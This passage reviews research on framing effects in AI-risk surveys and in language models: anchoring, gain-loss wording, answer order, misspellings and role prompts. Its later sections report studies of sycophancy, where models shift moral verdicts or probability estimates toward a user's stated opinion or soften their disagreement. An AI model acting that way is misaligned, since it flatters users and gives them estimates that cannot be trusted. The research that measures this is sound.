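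AI Impacts counters that if researchers gave 5% only because they had not thought about the question, those who had thought more should give less. In 2023, the median among those who had thought more was higher, at 9%. This is evidence against carelessness as the source of the high numbers, but the higher median may also reflect that people already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of using a percentage scale, because both groups answered in percentages.

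To settle the matter, researchers would need to give experts the odds version. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet done this with superforecasters or domain experts, and no later trial seems to have appeared. Grace and colleagues randomly vary several other features of their questions, so their survey could easily include the odds version.

Even then, finding no change between percentages and odds would be hard to interpret. A researcher who has often said "5%" in conversation will convert it to 1 in 20, which shows that the researcher is consistent but not that the original 5% was free of anchoring. Respondents who had never put a number on the risk would be the most informative.

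### What anchors do to language models

Anchoring experiments on models bear on one half of the odds experiment, the example numbers. Many of them use an anchoring index, which compares answers after a high anchor with answers after a low one. For quantities that can vary by large factors, the index is

A = (ln E<sub>high</sub> − ln E<sub>low</sub>) / (ln N<sub>high</sub> − ln N<sub>low</sub>),

where N is the number shown and E is the estimate that follows. A model that ignores the number scores 0, and one that copies it scores 1.

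Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked six model configurations to estimate about 50 factual quantities. Before each estimate, the prompt gave either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator. Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed. The high and low anchors differed by a factor of 2.25, and estimates from Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without reasoning, differed by a factor of about 2.15 (an index of about 0.95). Estimates from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, differed by 3% (an index of 0.04).

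The low scores may owe more to knowledge than to sound judgement. In preliminary trials, GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and an index between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The study notes that copying the anchor may be rational in the second case, because the prompt contains no other information. Unlike the model, people are partly swayed by anchors even when they know something about the answer.

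Whether a model follows an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models resisted anchors, while models with low confidence followed them even when their own estimates were accurate.

The probability of extinction from AI is not an established fact, but unlike an invented quantity, it is discussed widely in models' training data, which includes published estimates. Rare-event examples should have little effect on a model that treats one of these estimates as the known answer, but they could have a very large effect on a model that has no firm figure. The anchoring results so far are consistent with either outcome.

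Design choices also affect what such experiments find. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models graded work lower when the prompt included information about an earlier score. That information contained more than the score, so the study warns against attributing the whole effect to the number. The institute's survey has a similar problem. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different questions, anchor distances, prompts and rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of one anchoring test. It aimed to show that such choices can change whether researchers conclude that models anchor at all. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six open models, and its results were mostly positive but varied a lot from one model to another.

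### Reasoning and warnings

Studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces anchoring in models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning helped more than the other remedies it tried, though none removed the effect. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no benefit from reasoning.

Kraishan gave seven models management scenarios and had them answer each on a scale with 7 or 11 options. In the five anchoring scenarios, an irrelevant number (the anchor) shifted the answers by 16% of the length of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 11–22%. On an 11-option scale, that is between one and two options. Every model's answers moved towards the anchor. Letting models think for longer did not reliably reduce the shift.

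The two results may be compatible. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in more than reasoning, and they may be able to recall more of the answers. Kraishan compared two of the models with near-identical or identical versions that had reasoning switched off, which better isolates the effect of reasoning. However, the models did not always use all the reasoning tokens they were allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of about 600 of the 8,192 allowed. Five scenarios are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

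Instructions have done little to reduce anchoring either. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift in all five of Kraishan's scenarios, but only from about 16% of the scale to 15%, a difference that chance could explain (p = .057). In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, telling gpt-oss-120b that it was taking an anchoring test made it follow the anchor slightly more closely. Jhang also cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still anchored when told to ignore the number.

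Asking for several estimates at once has mixed effects. When Jhang had models give five weighted estimates and averaged them, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Using this method as a safeguard in a survey of models could therefore make the problem worse for some of them.

### Changing the scale for models

None of these anchoring experiments uses catastrophic risks or chances as small as one in a million, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the odds experiment on models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) used forecasting questions to test a prompt designed to prevent anchoring, but the prompt still required an answer between 0% and 100%.

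Jhang comes closest to testing the scale itself. In one experiment, models answered probability problems on scales with different upper limits. When the limit was below 100, they copied numbers from the question much less often, but their answers were less accurate. An earlier pilot varied the scale and the anchor together. GPT-4o mini's averaged estimates differed between high and low anchors by 3.3 percentage points on a 0–100 scale and by 0.9 on a 0–13 scale. The scale may therefore change how much an anchor shifts estimates, which is the combined effect c that the institute's survey could not separate. This is weak evidence, because the pilot used only four problems per version and an old model.

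Models have little trouble converting between formats when the prompt contains the numbers they need. Jhang gave models the numbers for a probability calculation either as percentages or as counts out of 10,000, and their single answers were close to correct. So if a model puts the probability of extinction at 10% in one conversation and 1 in a million in another, poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason.

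Such a test would need all four versions in the institute's design, each in a new conversation. A model that starts from 10%, the typical answer in Kauk's study, would have to answer about 1 in 5 million to match the public's shift for AI extinction. Run-to-run variation could not hide an effect of that size. To isolate the effect of the examples, the experimenter could keep the odds scale and change the least likely example from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. A model with an index of 1 would then raise its answer a hundredfold. The people who choose the least likely example would do the same, so the same measure would work for both.

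It is harder to find out which format gives more accurate answers with models than with people. Few people know the annual rate of deaths from bee stings, so it makes a good test question. For a model, the figure is probably in the training data, so the scale and the examples may not affect its answer. A test of models would need questions about rare events whose rates nobody had published before the models' training ended.

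## Gain and loss wording

Gain-loss wording describes the same outcomes in terms of either lives or money saved or lives or money lost. Psychologists have studied its effect far more than any other framing effect in this field, and it is one of the few that researchers have also tested on many language models.

### The disease problem

The best-known test comes from Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. A disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between two programs. One group reads about lives saved and another reads about lives lost:

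| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | Saves 200 people | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody |
| Loss wording | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

Both rows describe the same two programs, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. Yet *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share choosing the sure option fell from 72% under gain wording to 22% under loss wording, a shift of −2.2 in log-odds.

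The usual explanation is prospect theory, also by Kahneman and Tversky. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. A simple version gives a gain of x the value x<sup>σ</sup> and a loss of x the value −x<sup>σ</sup>, with σ below 1. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) fitted σ = 0.87 to people's choices between money gambles. With that figure, and without the theory's adjustments to probabilities, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 100 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a value of 87, so the theory predicts that people will choose the sure option. Losing 400 for certain has a value of −184 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 has a value of −174, so it predicts that they will choose the gamble.

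This is the cleanest framing test because the outcomes are identical under both wordings, whereas the HLMI and FAOL questions are arguably about different things. A respondent may reasonably prefer either program, since both save 200 people on average, but has no good reason to switch when only the description changes. A small doubt remains, because "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated and some readers may take it to mean at least 200.

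The original gap of 50 percentage points is probably larger than usual. *CogBias* (2026) reports that reviews of the human experiments found a robust effect of moderate size.

### Six models and 198 students

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) reports 11,519 choices by six models on four problems of this kind, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model saw every problem in both wordings, always in a new conversation. In some conditions, the model could open two, three or four of seven information cards about the options before choosing.

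| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Even the smallest effect, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is about −2.1 in log-odds, close to the shift in the original human experiment. None of the six is among the newest models, and all answered without reasoning. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024.

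The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 comparisons, but this does not show that more information makes models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they gave a model that had leaned towards gambling under loss wording new reasons not to. The cards also described outcomes in both gain and loss terms, and the models received them through a different, two-step prompt. More information did not always narrow the gap, since GPT-4o-mini's rose from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four.

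Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original problems to 198 students at Penn State. When students had opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 30). Students who had opened more cards showed no clear gap.

The student comparison is much weaker than the comparison between models. All students saw the outbreak and the fund first, in gain wording, and then the storm and the wildfire, in loss wording, so the gap could come from the topics or from fatigue. Students opened at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions but 54% of the loss decisions, which suggests that many were hurrying by the end. They also chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have differed in other ways.

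GPT-4.1's results show how misleading such a design can be. Its gap with cards was between 0 and 2 points on the four problems that the students saw, but between 7 and 22 points on the same problems with the wordings swapped. Almost all of this difference came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain", the version closest to the published disease problem.

### Jev and the famous original

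Familiarity with the disease problem may affect how models answer it. Imperatrice and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by giving the original scenario and an edited version to Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option rather than written text.

Jev's choices hardly changed. In the original problem, it chose the sure option in every response under gain wording and in 97% under loss wording. The few exceptions all came when the gamble was listed first. But the average probability it gave to the gamble rose by 34 points.

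With two options, Jev's confidence equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely option. Average confidence fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%, so the gamble's probability rose from about 5% to about 40%. This shift of 2.5 in log-odds is slightly larger than the original shift in people's choices. Jev selects whichever option is above 50%, so the shift had little effect on its choices and would have been almost undetectable in a study that recorded only those.

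In the edited scenario, Jev chose the sure option every time, and loss wording lowered the probability it gave the gamble by 11 points on average. A general tendency to gamble under loss wording should have appeared in both scenarios. The reversal suggests that Jev was responding partly to the famous text, which its training data may have included along with discussions of how people answer it.

The same study found an even sharper contrast for another classic problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original problem, but wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version and in 54% of responses to 30 further versions. Testing Jev only on the original would have suggested that it had mastered the rule. AI researchers broke the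 same rule when they rated extinction through loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI in general.

Imperatrice and colleagues caution that the contrast does not prove memorization. They used only one edited gain-loss scenario, which may have differed from the original in other relevant ways. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain why, without cards, all six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models showed large gaps on problems about less famous subjects. However, those problems kept the original's structure and numbers (600, 400 and 200), so a model could still have recognized them.

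### Reasoning helps when there is something to calculate

Ge and colleagues gave the same money gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Gain-loss wording had almost no effect on reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it affected conversational models more than it affected people. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of this difference.

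But the gain and loss versions of these gambles had different outcomes. In one gain version, respondents chose between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. In the loss version, they would lose those amounts instead. The gamble averages 4,000, so someone who cares only about the average should gamble in the gain version and accept the certain loss in the loss version. Switching is the right response to these different questions, and reasoning models could get it right by working out the averages.

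Zhang and colleagues asked models for advice about the same outcomes, stating one probability as either the chance of success or the chance of failure. They usually didn't specify how much the person valued each outcome. Across seven models, the recommendation changed with the wording in 32% of cases. The figure was about 33% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini's fell to 14% in a smaller test with more conversational prompts. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from framing effects mainly when it can calculate the answer, and it can't calculate the probability of extinction from AI.

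Nearly all of the changed recommendations moved into or out of "uncertain", and very few went from yes to no (0.6% of all cases). Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings for the action by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. Three people who rated a sample of the answers without knowing the wording found a similar rise. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 when it was 80%.

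Stating both probabilities in the prompt nearly removed the effect. In the smaller test, it reduced changes in recommendations from 34% of cases to 7%, about the same rate as when the same prompt was repeated. Telling models to work out the missing probability themselves was less effective, and recommendations still changed in 23% of cases.

### A vote and a nuclear crisis

Two larger studies show how widely models can differ, though neither is a pure test of gain-loss wording. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026), Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote by all living people. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless B gets enough votes. The first wording began by guaranteeing that anyone who chose A would survive. The second left out that guarantee and said that everyone survives if most people choose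 B. Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% to the second.

The shift is large, at 3.9 in log-odds, but some of it may be reasonable. The best choice depends on what other people will do, and they are presumably reading the same text. Although the study treats the two wordings as logically equivalent, a voter who sees the second may expect more people to cooperate, which makes B safer.

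Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%, which could be due to chance. The overall shift was 25 points with visible reasoning and 76 without it. But the two groups contained largely different models, and those with visible reasoning chose B only about once in 362 responses to the first wording, so the log-odds can't reliably show whether reasoning reduced the effect.

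The second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), tested eight models' advice in nuclear crises, using 76 escalation scenarios with and without added sentences about the stakes. Typical additions said that analysts saw a critical threat to national survival or that some decision makers favored a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the additions raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

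These additions give the adviser new information, so they change the question. A model that recommends more force when national survival is at stake isn't necessarily inconsistent, and one whose answers don't change isn't necessarily more reliable. Even DeepSeek's shift was only 0.5 in log-odds. Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. All five runs of a prompt agreed in only 43% of cases, so Jensen and colleagues needed many scenarios to detect shifts of a few points.

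### Parallel with people, but not yet with experts

Models and people usually respond in the same direction. Loss wording made all six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models more willing to gamble, as it did Tversky and Kahneman's respondents. Jev's reversal in the edited scenario is the main exception. The match is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it looks, because a model could reproduce the published human result without anything like the human reaction to losses.

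The gaps for people and models do not match well in size. The gap was 50 points in the original human experiment and 19 among students who read little, compared with 27 to 79 points among the six models. No study has given people and models the same disease problems with properly balanced wordings, so it is unknown whether the typical model reacts more strongly than the typical person.

There is less agreement about when the effect appears. It has been replicated in people for decades, but in models it depends on the developer, whether the model reasons, and whether the task has a calculable answer. Reading more seemed to reduce the effect in most models, but it's unclear from the student data whether the same happens in people.

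Results are mixed on how much harmless rewording affects models. Rewriting the problems without altering the facts or the gain or loss wording changed the no-card gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues, however, found almost the same average effect after rewriting their prompts. The students saw only one version of each problem, so neither result can be compared with a human one.

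None of these comparisons involves AI researchers judging AI risk. They provide evidence that language models respond to gain and loss wording in some of the same ways as people in general, but they don't test whether the similarity extends to experts.

### From gambles to forecasts

The disease problem gives respondents the probabilities and asks which option they prefer, whereas questions about extinction and timelines ask them to estimate a probability. Prospect theory explains why a certain loss feels worse than a gamble, but it doesn't explain why describing an outcome as a loss would make it seem more likely. A large framing effect on choices between gambles therefore doesn't imply a large effect on forecasts.

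Loss wording could still affect forecasts by drawing attention to what might go wrong. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study, in which models rated an action as riskier even though its probability of success hadn't changed. But the prompt gave the models that probability, whereas a forecaster has to estimate it.

The extinction question would be easy to test. AI Impacts' three versions all ask for the chance of a catastrophe. Another group of researchers, or the same model in a new conversation, could give the chance that humanity will *avoid* extinction and similarly severe disempowerment. The two chances should add up to 100%, but GPT-5.1's frequent failures on this kind of check suggest that they may not. The existing results don't show whether the total would be above or below 100%. If the pattern in the risk ratings carries over, the total may be close to 100%,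 because the wording mattered least when a good outcome was likely, and most researchers and models give humanity a good chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Gain and loss wording suits timeline questions less well because the arrival of HLMI is neither clearly a gain nor clearly a loss. Describing it as diseases cured or jobs lost would add new content to the question. Asking for the chance that HLMI will *not* be feasible by 2047 would test whether forecasts of opposite outcomes are consistent, but not whether gain-loss wording matters.

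Gambles are more directly relevant to decisions about AI, such as whether to accept a certain loss from delaying a powerful system to reduce a small chance of disaster. Someone could describe that choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost without changing the numbers. No published study appears to have tested both descriptions on AI researchers or language models.

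## Answer order, typing errors and the asker's opinion

Reversing a list of answers or misspelling a word gives a respondent no new information about the subject, so a considered answer should stay the same. If a model's answers change, its agreement with people on other wordings is weaker evidence that it responds as people do. An asker's opinion is a harder case because another person's view can be evidence, though usually weak.

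### Wordings that shift people and misspellings that don't

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, made one of the first systematic comparisons. They took multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey run by Pew Research, and changed them in five ways that earlier studies had found to affect people:

| Change to the question | Usual effect on people |
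|---|---|
| Ask for agreement with a statement | More people agree |
| Ask about "forbidding" instead of "not allowing" | Answers differ, though the meaning is the same |
| Reverse a written list of options | Options near the top gain |
| Add "don't know" beside a middle option | People with no view spread over both |
| Remove the middle option | People stay near the middle and avoid the extremes |

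They also misspelled the questions in three ways, from a few wrong letters to words with every letter scrambled except the first and last ("pvarite citziens"). In all, there were 2,578 pairs of questions, and nine models answered each version 50 times.

A model that responded like people would shift in the human direction after the five changes and not shift after misspellings, but none of the nine did both. Some shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and all shifted significantly after misspellings. Llama 2 70B, which had no post-training, came closest, but misspellings still changed its answers to three of the five sets of questions.

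Post-training seemed to make models less like people. Tjuatja and colleagues compared three Llama 2 models with their post-trained chat versions. The chat versions reacted less to most of the wording changes that shift people's answers, and more to misspellings. Where misspellings affected both versions, the chat version's answers shifted more in 21 of 27 cases, and its shifts were 68% larger on average. But this comparison covers only one model family, and all nine models are now old.

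The comparison with people is also indirect, because Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected human pattern from earlier research instead of putting their own questions to people. They cite a warning from two researchers who had assumed that people would do badly when given irrelevant or misleading instructions, then tested people and found that the assumption was wrong. Some pairs of wordings also changed the question. In one pair, the first version asked whether voting is a privilege that the law can limit, and the second asked whether it is a fundamental right. A respondent could reasonably react to that difference, so a model's failure to shift as people do isn't always a fault.

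### First option or last option

People tend to favor early options in surveys they read and late options in surveys they hear. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, expected models to favor the first option, as readers do. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, made ten kinds of change to the questions, and repeated every version 25 times, for 167,400 simulated interviews.

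All nine models favored the last option, choosing an answer more often when it moved from the top of the list to the bottom. The increase ranged from 5% to more than 2,000% (for Llama 3.1 8B). Rupprecht and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to favor the last option in spoken surveys. This is weak evidence that models respond like people, because people tend to favor the first option in written surveys, so either preference would have matched human behavior.

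The direction also varies across studies. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* tested 43 models and found a bias towards answers labelled "A". *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that correcting for order and labels spreads models' survey answers more evenly over the options, as one would expect if many of the models had no real preference among them.

Larger models' answers changed less in Rupprecht and colleagues' tests. In over half of cases, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers after a change to the prompt, while Llama 3.2 1B did so in fewer than 5%. But this measure partly picks up run-to-run variation, which was greater in smaller models. A model that chose between two options at random, with equal chances, would produce the same split in two sets of 25 runs only about 11% of the time, even with the same prompt. Size can't be the only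 factor either, since reversing the options left Mistral 7B's answers unchanged for 68% of questions, compared with 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times larger.

Wrong letters disrupted the models more than swapped letters did, and for most models a paraphrase was more disruptive than a few synonyms. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options was the most disruptive change for every model but one.

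Order seems to matter less in current models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on moral questions and found that the option listed first gained only 2.1 percentage points. Its questions offered two answers rather than a long scale, so the age of the models may not explain the whole difference.

The main questions about AI risk are less prone to this problem because AI Impacts asks researchers to type a number. Kauk gave models a list of four causes of catastrophe but shuffled it on every call, so a preference for one position cannot explain why the models chose loss of control so often.

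Questions that offer ranges are more exposed to the effects of answer position. When Rupprecht and colleagues offered eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle one significantly more often than any other. The middle of the seven ranges at the Harvard event was 40–60%, so a model that gives 10% when asked for a number might choose a much higher range from that list. No one seems to have checked this, though it would be easy to do.

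Some evidence suggests that where a survey divides its scale into ranges may push people's answers up or down. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an experiment in which people used a slider, a set of buttons or a blank space to give their probability of doom from AI before and after reading an argument about it. It reports that buttons produced substantially lower starting estimates, perhaps because two of them covered values below 5%. The Harvard survey had only one option in that range.

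### Easy questions that models must get right every time

Even the newest models are not fully consistent on questions with a correct answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four similar questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

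Random mistakes explain some of this drop. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of its tries will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time, whatever the wording. The variants can also change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and they have little to do with a written question about extinction. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

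The exam shows that a single correct answer can hide unreliability, but it doesn't show how much of that unreliability comes from wording. Unreliability is even harder to notice on a question about extinction, because nobody can mark the answer wrong.

### When the asker states an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the user's stated view. Early measurements counted how often a model agreed with the user. One widely used set of questions, described in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), covers opinions on philosophy, politics and natural language processing. A model may agree with a user for other reasons, so a simple count needs a control.

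Huang and Zhang built one in. A model first judged whether an action in a short story was wrong. The user then replied with one line and asked for the verdict again. In the control, the conversation was identical except that this line was missing. The table gives the rise in changed verdicts, in percentage points, compared with the control:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
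|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5's answers did not change. Across the models tested, sensitivity to the user's opinion was almost unrelated to sensitivity to questioning (average rank correlation of −0.01). A model that keeps its answer when a user asks whether it is sure may therefore still change it when a user says that AI fears are overblown.

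The effect was much larger when a model was unsure. Huang and Zhang asked each model about each of the 240 stories many times beforehand. An opposing opinion changed verdicts by about 40 points more on stories where a model's earlier answers had been divided than on stories where they had been unanimous. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten most divided stories and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones.

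This matters for AI risk because models' estimates of extinction vary a good deal between runs, which suggests the estimates may be easy to shift. The size of the effect does not carry over directly to probability estimates, since a probability can move by a point or two while a moral verdict has to flip completely. People are similarly less affected by wording when they are confident of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for that pattern in their nine models and found no consistent sign of it, though they changed the wording rather than adding an opinion.

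The way a user words an opinion also affects models' answers to factual questions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 questions, with and without a suggested answer. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. But this wording changes the question to what "we" think, and X can be a correct reply to that, so not all of the drop is sycophancy.

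The user's confidence had a large effect on sycophancy, while claims of expertise made little difference. *SWAY* (2026) measures how far a model's agreement shifts between prompts that push in opposite directions, and found larger shifts when users sounded more committed. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that professed certainty affects sycophancy. *SWAY*'s method doesn't require a correct answer, so it would suit a question about extinction.

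The evidence on model size is mixed. Seo and colleagues found that larger models adopted wrong opinions less often. Yet *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes early work in which larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often. The early work dealt largely with opinions and with models from several years ago, and either difference could explain the conflict.

Models also soften their disagreement more readily than they reverse it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared what seven models told users with the models' independent evaluations. Models that partly agreed in their independent evaluation often fully agreed with the user or took no position, but models rarely or never switched from disagreement to agreement. If a question about extinction works the same way, a model that would otherwise answer 10% might tell an alarmed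 user 15%, and the change could easily go unnoticed.

### Is the model deferring or learning?

After reading an opinion, models sometimes change their answers to please the asker and sometimes because they treat the opinion as evidence. Pleasing the asker can't fully explain the results of two studies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contained a user's belief and a contradicting claim from an apparently reliable source, models sided with the source more often than with the user. In Seo and colleagues' tests, a wrong answer from an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than any version of the user's own opinion except the one with "we".

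For extinction, the rules of probability limit how much of a shift could be reasonable. After learning of an opinion, a forecaster should multiply the odds of catastrophe by

P(the asker holds this opinion, given catastrophe) / P(the asker holds this opinion, given no catastrophe).

Going from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. That increase is justified only if the asker's worry is 2.25 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. One anonymous person's worry is hardly that informative, especially to a model whose training text already includes many people's opinions, so a shift of this size would be mostly sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 work that found models move further towards users' beliefs than this kind of calculation justifies.

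An opinion from an AI researcher who gives reasons adds information and so changes the question, which may justify a larger shift in the answer.

### Answers that look good

A respondent may also shift towards whatever answer seems most acceptable to others, even if the asker has expressed no view. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues found this in personality tests they gave to models in 2023 (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*). When GPT-4 answered 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling it that it was taking a personality test had an effect similar to asking it five questions at once. Rewriting the questions so that agreement meant the opposite cut the shift by about half, so a habit of agreeing explains only part of the shift.

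*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a related "harmlessness bias", in which models that imitate human respondents do worst on sensitive topics because they give socially desirable answers.

It is unclear which answer about extinction is most socially desirable, since a very low number might seem complacent and a very high one hysterical. A figure near 10% avoids both, so social desirability could help explain why models agree so closely, but overlapping training data would explain this equally well. Researchers may also feel pressure to give an acceptable answer when a survey asks about the dangers of their own work, but AI Impacts has no measure of this.

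Refusing to answer is another way to avoid a sensitive topic. In Rupprecht and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B failed to give a usable answer to 91.3% of questions about elections. Missing or unusable answers are no longer much of an obstacle for the extinction question, since 96.7% of the replies Kauk collected in 2026 were valid.

### Telling a model who it is

Assigning a model a role can change its answer by changing the question. A model told to "answer as an AI researcher would" has to predict what researchers would say. If it relies on the 2023 survey, a good answer is about 5%, even if it would give a different figure without the role. A model told to answer as a superforecaster could reasonably give 0.38%, the median in the 2022 tournament. Reporting either figure as the model's own estimate would again confuse a forecaster's probability with a guess about other people's views.

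*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contains the most explicit role prompts about AI risk. One tells a model to respond as someone who believes AI could pose an existential risk, and the other as someone who does not. Both tell it to answer "Yes" to statements that fit the assigned view. A model that follows these instructions will give opposite answers to the two prompts, which shows that it can follow instructions but doesn't measure how firmly it holds an opinion.

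"You are an expert forecaster" is more ambiguous, because it might only encourage the model to be careful. *LLM alignment experiment* varied roles along with keywords in prompts to GPT-4o. It suggests that a word like "reassure" signals which answer the user would welcome, so the model gives a good outcome a higher probability. The experiment is too small to establish this explanation.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) found that a user's stated identity, expertise or beliefs could change the accuracy of a model's factual answers, and sometimes led to refusals or confusion about roles.

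### What researchers may infer about the surveyor

Respondents can guess a surveyor's views without being told. Scientific American discusses effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons, and reports that critics think the AI Impacts survey's wording and its backers' apparent views tilt the answers. The invitation did not mention risk, which limits this effect, but a researcher who knew AI Impacts by reputation could still guess its views. To measure the effect, AI Impacts would have to send the same questions to two random groups under different organizations' names, and it has not reported such a test.

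The experiment with 500 people comes closer, although the participants were not AI experts and read arguments rather than a bare opinion. Their estimates of doom rose by about 1.3% on average, presumably percentage points. One argument was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. In a comment on the AI Impacts page, a reader discusses why this argument *lowered* estimates. One possible reason is that many people had started above 5% and moved towards the experts. Another reader points out that adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the shift.

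Some of the changes in people's answers were probably due to imprecision. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, and it is hard to hit the same number twice on one. This gives a rough idea of the noise between repeated answers, which the expert survey did not measure.

People and models both tend to move towards a view they have just read. The results cannot show which moves more, because Huang and Zhang counted changed verdicts after a single line of opinion, while AI Impacts measured changes in probability after an argument.

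### An alarmed asker and a sceptical one

Kauk's prompt contained no opinion or role, and there was no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). Nobody appears to have published a version in which the asker first expresses alarm or scepticism about AI and then asks the model for a probability of extinction.

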